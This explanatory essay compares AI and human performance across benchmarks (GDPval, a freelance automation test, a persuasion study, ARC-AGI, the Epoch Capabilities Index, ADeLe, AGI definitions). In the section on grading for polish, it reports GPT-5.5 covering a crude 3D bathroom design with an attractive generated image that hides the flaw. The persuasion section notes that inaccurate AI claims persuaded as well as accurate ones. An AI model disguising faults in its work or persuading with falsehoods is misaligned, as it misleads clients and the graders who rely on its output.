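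The two benchmarks also use different standards. A GDPval grader can prefer a model's report even if neither report is good enough to send to a client. An evaluator of a freelance project must reject unacceptable work, including work with a single critical flaw. This difference is smaller than it sounds, because the automation rate is also a kind of win-or-tie rate that requires work to be at least as good as the freelancer's. The freelance evaluators also know which deliverable is the AI's, which may make them stricter.

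Two of the researchers re-examined 50 randomly chosen projects to check whether evaluators had been too strict, and found no AI work that evaluators had wrongly rejected. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as 5.8%. Correcting for an error rate that high would raise the first top score from 2.5% to about 8%, still far below the GDPval scores of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time, so this is weaker evidence than it seems.

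### Do graders reward polish?

GDPval's first results suggest that the appearance of a model's work strongly affects its score. Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for formatting and layout and GPT-5 for accuracy, and Claude scored almost 9 points higher. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues used a longer prompt to tell GPT-5 to check its work and look at every page before submitting it. The black squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 points, although the prompt added no professional knowledge.

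Brand and Burnham worry that little is known about how either benchmark gets its judges to think like paying customers instead of reacting to superficial features. Patwardhan and colleagues deliberately counted style and appearance because professionals care about them. Their graders also had to justify each choice in writing, and the most common reason Claude lost was that it had not followed the instructions, so graders did look beyond the layout at least sometimes. Text running off the edge of a slide is also a real defect that a client would be right to mark down.

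Faults hidden by a good appearance are a bigger problem. For one freelance project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom in 3D and produce realistic pictures of it. Its 3D design was crude and misshapen, so it used an image generator to make an attractive picture instead. Only someone who opened the 3D file would notice. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models, but the judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% instead of 6.3%. The Center attributes the error to the judge's limited ability to use the professional software needed to inspect the files. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

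Human evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each verdict in the first round. That was probably enough when most of the AI work was obviously broken. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluations to need more time as the work improves. Without that time, evaluators will miss more faults and the measured automation rate will be too high.

A preference also doesn't show how bad the losing work was. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. These experts preferred GPT-5's version in 23% of cases and considered about half of its deliverables acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated about 29% bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% catastrophic, a category that covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis. Since GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, this suggests that around 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use and about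 2% were dangerous. An employer would probably find these figures more useful than the win-or-tie rate.

### Working out what the client wants

In both benchmarks, the model receives complete instructions and submits its work once. Professionals often have to find out what a client wants, show a draft and revise it in response to feedback. Someone has already done much of that work when a benchmark task begins. A brief that specifies a marquise-cut stone and two colours of gold may have taken several conversations with a customer who at first asked only for "something different".

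To test how models handle missing context, Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find particular data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse and had trouble working out the missing context. The experiment doesn't show whether professionals would cope better, because nobody gave them the shortened prompts. A professional at work could also ask for the missing details, which the test did not allow.

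The designers of both benchmarks accept this limitation. Patwardhan and colleagues say they are working on more interactive tasks, though they point out that experts rated 89% of the existing tasks as specified about as clearly as real assignments. Mazeika and colleagues excluded tutoring, project management and other jobs that depend on clients or teammates, and warn that an AI with a perfect score might still be worse than people at such work. Brand and Burnham conclude that high scores would mean people spend more of their time delegating and checking, not that AI could take over whole professions. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later result that fits this conclusion. Epoch AI tested six models on its own office work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

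### Measuring the effect of the work

Researchers can avoid relying on graders' opinions by measuring the work's effect, but this is often impractical. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, left out search engine optimisation because its results take time to appear. Persuasion is easier to measure, since researchers can ask people what they think before and after a conversation.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI model that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.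 The persuasive effect is the difference in final agreement between the participants who received the arguments and the control group, adjusted for starting views.

The strongest human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policy statements, spent about 8 paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three later returned for about 8 hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

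| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models beat every group of human persuaders, and no individual persuader in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI average. The human baseline was much more demanding than in most benchmarks because the persuaders were skilled, prepared and well paid. But the experiments used only text, and other experts, such as salespeople or politicians, might do better.

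The AI's advantage depended on speed and length. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The rules also held people back somewhat, since they could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. The restricted comparison is better for judging who argues better word for word, but the unrestricted one is more useful to a campaign deciding whom to put on its chat service, because nobody would slow the AI down in practice.

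Work that achieves the measured effect can still be poor in other respects. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, but inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. A grader who checked the facts might therefore rank the persuaders differently.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI was about three times as effective, but the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

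Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those from the first three experiments who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, so the AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

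## What do tests that ordinary people can pass reveal about models?

A model can compete with elite debaters and film editors partly because it has read so much. The ARC-AGI tests are meant to remove that advantage. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the first version in 2019, defined intelligence as how efficiently someone learns a new skill, whatever skills they already have, so he wrote puzzles that need almost no knowledge. Untrained people solve one in about 30 seconds on average, but for years language models failed most of them. A model that can pass the bar exam is unlikely to fail such a puzzle for lack of facts, so if it fails, it probably lacks an ability that the puzzle requires.

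The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives "easy for humans, hard for AI" as the design rule for every version. This rule guarantees a gap between people and models at launch, as with SuperGLUE and Humanity's Last Exam, so the gap's initial size is less informative than its cause and duration.

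### A puzzle and a game

ARC-AGI-1 and 2 consist of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 × 30 cells. An invented example has three pairs of "before" and "after" grids. In the first pair, the "before" grid contains three blue rectangular outlines, and in the "after" grid red fills the largest. In the second pair, the largest outline has a gap in one side, and red fills the second largest instead. In the third pair, the outlines are green, but red still fills the largest one without a gap. A person concludes that the rule is to fill the largest closed outline with red, and applies it to a fourth grid that has no "after". The answer counts only if every cell is right. Solving the puzzle takes a sense of objects, size and what it means to be inside something, but no language or schooling.

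ARC-AGI-3 is a set of short video games that come with no instructions, rules or stated goals (ARC Prize, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts.

One of the games, tu93, resembles a maze. A new player has to try the controls to work out which shape is theirs and what blocks it. They have no firm evidence of the goal until they reach a winning position and the level ends. The game also has guards and moving patrols, so the player must learn how fights work and predict where a patrol will be next turn. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. Of the 13 people who tried tu93, nine completed all nine levels.

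### How many people can solve them?

Human testing became much more thorough with each version. For ARC-AGI-1, two people tried the private tasks and scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025*. For ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation tested more than 400 untrained people and kept only tasks that at least two of them solved within two attempts. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) lists large-scale testing of a diverse group among the main aims of the redesign.

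For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation paid nearly 500 members of the public to attend 90-minute sessions in San Francisco. They received between $115 and $140, plus $5 for each game they completed. About ten people tried each game, once each, and the Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. It excluded sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort. The final benchmark has 135 games, of which 25 are public, 55 are for testing commercial models and 55 are for a competition.

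The Foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games. This is true in the sense that at least two people completed each game, but many games that most people fail could meet that standard. Suppose only one person in five can complete a certain game, and ten people try it. The chance that none of them completes it is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, and the chance that exactly one does is 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹, or 27%, so the game qualifies 62% of the time. A benchmark could consist entirely of such games and still be "100% solvable by humans", although the average person would fail four games out of five.

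The real games are easier than that, but the average person is still far from 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) completed every level. All ten testers who tried one game finished it, while only 2 of 14 finished another. Nobody tried the whole set, since people got through about nine games in a session.

The average person scored 60% on ARC-AGI-2, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these tests, reports that roughly 75% of participants solved each task. The two sources may count unfinished attempts differently, but both figures are well below 100%.

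### Counting moves

ARC-AGI-3 measures how quickly a player learns by counting moves. For each level, the Foundation's baseline is the median number of moves taken by the people who completed it. A model's score for the level is (h/a)², where h is the baseline and a is the number of moves the model takes. A model that takes twice as many moves as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. A model can score slightly above 100% on one level to make up for a weaker one, but it can't score more than 100% for the game.

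Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A model that completes all five levels but takes twice the baseline number of moves scores 25%, less than the 40% (6/15) scored by a model that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck. The score therefore rewards fast learning over eventual success, which fits Chollet's definition but may surprise readers who take the score to be the share of games won.

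Because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed a level, a typical person scores below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the Foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, calls the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose a method that would give the result they wanted. The complaint about the 100% figure is fair, but even 48% is far above what AI scored at launch.

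The score also doesn't account for thinking time or cost. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a model can compute for any length of time between moves without penalty. GPT-6 Astra's best run in September cost $18,817 for the 55 games, or about $340 a game. The Foundation paid people about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### Scores from 2025 to late 2026

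Models overtook the average person on both tests within 18 months. The table combines figures from the Foundation's papers, ARC Prize's review of its 2025 competition, ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | – | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – | – |
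| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |
| Average person | | 60% | 48% (public games) | |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The Foundation had expected that models, even once able to finish the games, would need many more moves than people.

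### How much may a scaffold help?

The standard and adapted setups differ mainly in what they keep from earlier moves. The standard setup keeps the model's visible replies but discards its hidden reasoning. The version OpenAI examined in July also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. The adapted setup keeps the hidden reasoning too, and summarizes the record when it gets too long. OpenAI uses both features in its own products.

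OpenAI defends the adapted setup by arguing that the standard one made GPT-5.6 Sol work out each game afresh after every move. With the two memory settings switched on, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The average tester scored about 48% on the same games, so the settings closed 25 points of a gap of about 35. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but the Foundation's own tests of GPT-6 Astra showed an even larger difference between the two setups.

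The Foundation defends the standard setup on the grounds that one simple interface allows a fair comparison between companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The model can still write notes to itself, and the Foundation believes a future AGI should be able to decide what is worth noting. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also objects to OpenAI's use of the 99.9% score as evidence of AGI. But the results with different amounts of reasoning suggest that the standard score depends heavily on memory. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with its hidden reasoning switched off and only 17.5% with a little of it switched on. This may be because, with hidden reasoning off, the model did its thinking in its visible replies, which the scaffold kept.

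The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing a model with an unaided person. People remember why they made their last move, and someone who forgot their plan every few seconds would play badly. The setup also adds no knowledge of the games. The comparison is still inexact, because the testers had no scratch pad and the model keeps a far more detailed record of its thoughts than a person can.

The human testers also saw each frame of the games as a picture, while the models received it as text containing 4,096 numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception limits scores more than planning does. The Foundation disagrees, because models given a good strategy had solved some games from the same text.

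The comparison is unfair when the scaffold gives the model strategies or tools that the person lacks. Before launch, researchers at Duke University built a scaffold around three of the public games. On a variant of one other game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the scaffold and 97.1% with it, but on another it scored 0% both times. The Foundation reasonably concluded that such a score partly measures the people who designed the scaffold.

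Code has a similar effect even if the model writes it. In a separate test with a code sandbox, GPT-6 Astra built a maze solver for tu93, then added programs for fights and patrols. A model that can write a working copy of a game can try out moves in the copy without penalty and make only the best ones in the real game. The Foundation says these results measure the model and its tools together. A company choosing software would want that measurement, since it has no reason to withhold tools. Strands Agents tested its own software in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, where a general-purpose scaffold raised Claude Opus 5's score from the official 30.16% to 99.95%.

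The dispute matters less for a comparison with the average person, because GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% in the standard setup is already well above 48%. Faisal reports an even higher score of 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. However, the models played private games, and the 48% comes from public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as much harder, while ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public games as harder than the set used for commercial models. If the policy is right, people would probably score above 48% on that set, and the models' lead would be smaller.

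### Did the gap point to a missing ability?

Closing the gap between models and people on ARC-AGI-1 probably took more than training on more text. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* records that scores stayed below 20% until 2024, although language models had grown enormously by then. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored more than 75%, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. Like OpenAI's o1, which came out earlier that year, o3 worked through a long chain of reasoning before answering. Models without that step still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

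The cause of the early ARC-AGI-3 scores is less clear. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the Foundation studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and attributed their scores of under 1% to three recurring reasoning errors. OpenAI then looked at GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and traced much of its confusion to the scaffold. Both explanations are probably partly right, because better memory tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score but left it below the average person's, and only newer models closed the rest of the gap.

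A model can also improve on these tests by practising on similar puzzles, without getting better at learning in general. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model generate millions of puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successes. The Foundation believes this happened with the first two versions, deliberately or not. As evidence, it cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 matched numbers to the colours that ARC puzzles use, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the test.

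Entries to the Foundation's 2026 competition show how much specialised effort can raise scores. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2, about twelve times o3's score in 2025, though it is far too small to be a capable general assistant. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built for the competition around a modest open model. The system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3, which Frieder attributes to many separate design and training choices.

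This does not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra's score comes mainly from practice, since it played private games designed to differ from the public ones and had to discover their rules. The result shows that a model can learn small, unfamiliar worlds in fewer moves than most people need, which no leading model could do in March 2026. But the games have fixed rules and definite endings, and the Foundation had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls success on the test impressive but expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

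The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Finding such tasks that untrained people can do may be harder.

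## Can people and models be placed on one scale of ability?

GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond and 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in its standard setup. These scores do not show whether the model is better at science questions than at unfamiliar games, because the tests differ in difficulty and scoring. The GPQA score is the share of questions answered correctly, while the ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many moves the model makes. An average of the two would have no clear meaning, and adding easy questions to GPQA would raise it.

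Percentage points are not equal steps, even within one test. A model that improves from 50% to 60% makes 40 mistakes in 100 questions instead of 50. A model that improves from 89% to 99% also gains ten points, but it makes 1 mistake instead of 11.

A common scale needs a unit that means the same thing on every test. It also needs enough people or models that have each taken several tests, so that the difficulty of those tests can be compared. It can include both people and models only if tasks follow roughly the same order of difficulty for both. Its numbers must also relate to something familiar, since an ability of 2.6 means nothing by itself.

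### Item response theory

Examiners face a similar problem when students sit different exams. They often solve it with item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. In a common version, the chance that a test-taker answers an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The log-odds of success are a(θ − b), where θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both on the same scale. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The slope a controls how quickly that chance changes as ability moves away from difficulty.

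Suppose Ana takes an easy test and a hard one, Ben takes only the easy one and Cleo only the hard one. For simplicity, a is 1 and all the items within a test are equally hard. Ana scores 88% on the easy test (log-odds of 2) and 50% on the hard test (log-odds of 0). Her ability is the same for both, so the hard test must be 2 units harder. Ben and Cleo each score 50% on their own tests, so Cleo is 2 units more able than Ben. The formula also predicts that Ben would score about 12% on the hard test.

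The prediction for Ben depends on Ana's score. If the hard test is about payment software and she writes payment software for a living, her 50% makes the test look easier than it is for most people, and the prediction will be too high. Giving each person a single ability score works only if people who do better on one test generally do better on the other.

The scale also has no natural zero. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so the numbers give only relative positions until somebody ties them to an outside quantity. METR ties them to human working time. Nguyen and Fithian mention an older example, the Lexile Framework, which does something similar for reading.

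### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same formula to rank models, but treats each benchmark as a single item. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores covered about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. A computer searches for the model capabilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. The index used 41 benchmarks by June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

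Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Going from a score of 20% to 80% raises the log-odds by 2.77, which takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML (2.77/0.08) and about 13 on ARC-AGI (2.77/0.21). Because WeirdML has the smaller slope, the same improvement in percentage score reflects a much bigger improvement in capability on WeirdML than on ARC-AGI.

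The scale's units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The original GPT-4 then scores 126, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro is less than a point behind, so their order is uncertain. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. When the index was new, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year would mean the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, which matches METR's version 1.1 estimate of 131 days. The agreement is a useful check but not a fully independent one, because the 5-point rule comes from METR's horizons.

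None of these numbers measures how a model compares with a person. Epoch AI warns that an ECI value is meaningless in isolation and useful only for comparing models. Difficulty in the index means difficulty for language models, so a puzzle that most children can solve may rank as harder than a medical exam.

Adding people as extra test-takers would not solve this, because no single ability score for the average person fits the results of both ARC-AGI-2 and GPQA. The average person far outscored OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-2. But on GPQA, o3's predecessor o1 far outscored even highly trained people from other fields, which puts the average person well below o3 on that test.

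Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a model either. They chose it for simplicity, and it works fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average. The exceptions follow a pattern, in which several Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

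The index also inherits any faults in the benchmarks. If developers train their models to do well on popular tests, the index will overrate those models. Ho and colleagues point out that because the index uses whole benchmarks instead of individual questions, splitting one benchmark into two halves would nearly double its influence, although the questions would be the same.

### Rating what each item demands

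ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, starts from the test items instead of the test-takers. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) argue that an average score reveals little about what a system can do. For example, DeepSeek-R1 got 79.8% on a well-known school mathematics competition, but that average doesn't show how much more likely it was to solve the easiest problem than the hardest.

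Each item gets a rating on 18 kinds of demand. Eleven are mental abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five are fields of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the item is and how much work it involves. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above", with a written description and three example items for every level. For example, in a famous test of social understanding, the task is to predict where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. This item might rate 4 for understanding other people's minds and 0 for working with numbers.

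The scale for amount of work separates long tasks from hard ones. If a model gets single additions right 95% of the time, it will get every answer right on an item with ten additions only about 60% of the time. Someone who saw only that score might conclude that the model is poor at arithmetic.

A language model does the rating, so Zhou and colleagues could produce 289,944 ratings for 16,108 items. They tested 15 models and plotted each model's success against the level of each demand, which gives 18 separate ability estimates for each model. A model with levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities will probably fail an item that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. Knowledge depended mostly on model size, whereas models that reason at length before answering did better at logic, abstraction and, more surprisingly, social understanding.

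*Nature* published the work in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*. Its main advantage over the ECI is that a model's levels do not change when other models are added to the comparison. But a rating of 4 still refers only to a written description, and it is unclear how many people could do a level-4 item.

### From levels to shares of the world's population

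Romero and colleagues try to supply the missing human reference with the formula from the beginning, L = −log_B(p). Suppose 1% of the world's population could do an item. With a base of 10, L is 2, because 10² is 100 and one person in 100 succeeds. With a base of 5, L is log 100 / log 5, or about 2.9. The item is equally hard in both cases, but with base 5 each step up the scale divides the number of people who succeed by 5 instead of 10, so it takes more steps to reach one in 100.

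Zhou and colleagues had assumed a base of about 10 for all 18 scales. Checking this requires test results from people, and Romero and colleagues used five sources:

| Source | People tested | Items used (text only) |
|---|---|---|
| PISA | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS | Pupils aged about 9–10 and 13–14 | 300 |
| ICAR, a free set of reasoning tests | Two large samples with average ages of 25 and 26, and two small ones | 25 |
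| UK Biobank, a health study | 168,415 British adults aged 40–69 | 13 |
| ReliabilityBench | 189 residents of the US and UK | 401 |

None of these groups resembles the world's population, so a language model estimates what percentage of all people would succeed on each item. The prompt includes the item, a description of the test and the people who took it, and their success rate. The example prompt uses a PISA item in which 15-year-olds calculate a man's walking speed, using a formula that relates the length of his steps to how many he takes per minute. Their success rate was 19%. The model has to estimate how that rate would change for a population that includes adults who have forgotten their algebra and others who never went to school.

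### How accurate is the extrapolation?

Nobody knows the true success rate for the world, so Romero and colleagues tested the method on a smaller problem. They gave five language models the results of one group, such as women or the pupils of one country, and asked them to estimate the success rate of everyone who took the item. They also calculated the error from using the group's own success rate unadjusted.

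| | Average error, language models | Average error, no adjustment | Correlation, language models | Correlation, no adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3.0–4.3 points | 6.8 points | 0.92–0.98 | 0.95 |
| TIMSS | 12.1–16.4 points | 12.9 points | 0.53–0.71 | 0.83 |

On ICAR, the language models roughly halved the error. On TIMSS, the best two were less than a point better than no adjustment, and the other three were worse than no adjustment. All five were also worse than no adjustment at keeping the items in order of difficulty, which is the most important property of a difficulty scale. Romero and colleagues say better models and data may close the gap. That is possible, but the TIMSS results give no reason to trust the current estimates for the world.

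The errors varied by country. The correlation was about 0.59 for a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia. For a group that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, it was about 0.02, so the estimates gave almost no indication of which items were harder. Romero and colleagues take this as evidence that the method fails predictably, in places culturally distant from the models' training data. But the scale is meant to represent everyone, and only about one person in twenty lives in the main rich English-speaking countries.

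An error of 12 percentage points matters far more for hard items than for easy ones. If the true rate is 50% and the estimate is 62%, the base-10 level falls from 0.30 to 0.21. If the true rate is 1% and the estimate is 13%, it falls from 2 to 0.9. Hard items are the ones that matter for current models, and they have the least human data. In a group of 189 people, the lowest success rate above zero is one in 189, or level 2.3. Any higher level relies on the language model's estimate or on the written descriptions.

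Romero and colleagues use an analogy to answer the charge that the method is circular. We can take the average human foot as a unit of length, measure people's feet with it, and then measure everything else. This is a good defence of using people to define the scale, but the scale still depends on measuring people, and here a language model estimates their performance from limited evidence.

### What the calibration changed

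With these estimates, Romero and colleagues calculated a separate base for each kind of demand. They kept the items for which that demand was the highest, averaged the estimated difficulty at each rated level, and fitted a straight line. The slope of the line gives the base. The results were far from a uniform 10:

| Kind of demand | Base | Level of an item that 1% of people can do | Share who succeed at level 5 |
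|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumption | 10 | 2.0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Amount of work | 32 | 1.3 | 1 in 33 million |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 2.8 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | 9.8 | 1 in 10 |

If these bases are right, a model at level 5 for comprehension has matched the top tenth of humanity, while one at level 5 for amount of work has matched a level that only about 250 living people reach. Comparing levels directly across the original scales would therefore be a serious mistake. Romero and colleagues conclude that, relative to people, current models rank higher in knowledge than in other abilities.

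The exact bases are less reliable than the finding that they differ. The slope for understanding other minds came out negative, which would mean that people find harder items easier. The negative slope is probably due to having too few items at the upper levels. The base also doesn't account for where the fitted line starts. The fitted line for comprehension puts the share of people who could do a level-1 item at about 19%, but the formula with a base of 1.6 gives 63%.

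The world's population may not be the right comparison. It includes babies and people with dementia, so beating its average is easier than beating the average healthy adult, as Romero and colleagues acknowledge. They point out that the population only sets the scale. Researchers can then place any group on it, such as nurses or 15-year-olds, and compare a model with that group.

### Expert ratings at the OECD

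The OECD's AI Capability Indicators use expert judgment instead of extrapolation. They cover nine abilities: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, handling objects, and robotic intelligence. Each ability has five levels described in words, and the fifth corresponds to full human ability. The experts placed systems available up to the end of 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every ability.

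This approach can cover abilities that text benchmarks miss, such as picking up an unfamiliar object. It also produces results that a labour ministry can compare with what a job requires. But the levels are only ranks, so the step from 2 to 3 in vision may not be as large as the step from 2 to 3 in language, and an average across the nine scales would have the same problem as an average of test scores. The ratings also predate nearly two years of rapid progress, including the models' whole rise on ARC-AGI-2, so they should not be used to describe the models of late 2026.

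### Levels and scores for general intelligence

Some researchers want a scale that shows how close a system is to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI in 2023. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) explains, their scheme separates depth (how well a system does a task) from breadth (how many kinds of task it can do). The levels of depth correspond to percentiles of skilled adults. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody.

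Percentiles are easy to understand, but they depend on which "skilled adults" a model is compared with. GPT-4's bar exam score would rate as Expert among people who sat the exam in February, Competent among people sitting it for the first time, and just below Competent among people who passed.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) sets a different standard, the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of the human mind that psychologists built from decades of test results. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted human tests in ten areas, including reasoning, memory and perception, and combined the results into a score from 0% to 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with strong results for knowledge and very weak ones for storing long-term memories.

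The ten areas count equally, so a system that matched an educated adult in nine of them but could store no new memories would score 90%. Yet an employee with this profile would have to relearn the job every morning. The ten separate results are therefore much more informative than the total.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the evidence for the theory comes from people. That evidence does not show that the adapted tests measure the same thing in machines, and it does not justify the weights, which Hendrycks and colleagues chose specifically for AI.

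Google DeepMind's framework divides general intelligence into ten abilities, such as attention, learning and reasoning, and gives no total score. Burnell and colleagues propose to show where a system ranks on each ability within a representative sample of adults, using unpublished questions so that models will not have seen the answers. This is the soundest of the three designs because it requires researchers to measure the human distribution instead of assuming it. It is also the most expensive, and it lacked a full set of tests when Google announced it in March 2026 and launched a competition to build them.

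### Do abilities that go together in people go together in models?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Somebody with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be good at number puzzles, although there are many exceptions. Psychologists summarise this pattern as a general factor, called g. Because of this pattern, a short test can predict a fair amount about a person, including abilities it does not measure directly.

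Such tests may not work as well on models, because abilities that go together in people may not go together in models. A person who could answer PhD-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology would almost certainly be able to remember last week's conversation, but GPT-5 could answer such questions and still had great difficulty remembering last week's conversation. An employer can reasonably assume that a job applicant with a brilliant exam result has many ordinary abilities that nobody tested, but the same assumption about a model may be badly wrong.

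Models have something like a general factor of their own, or the ECI would not predict benchmark scores as well as it does. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis in which two factors explained most of the differences between models' scores. One was roughly general capability. The other, named "Claudiness" by the analyst, combined strength in coding with weakness in vision and mathematics.

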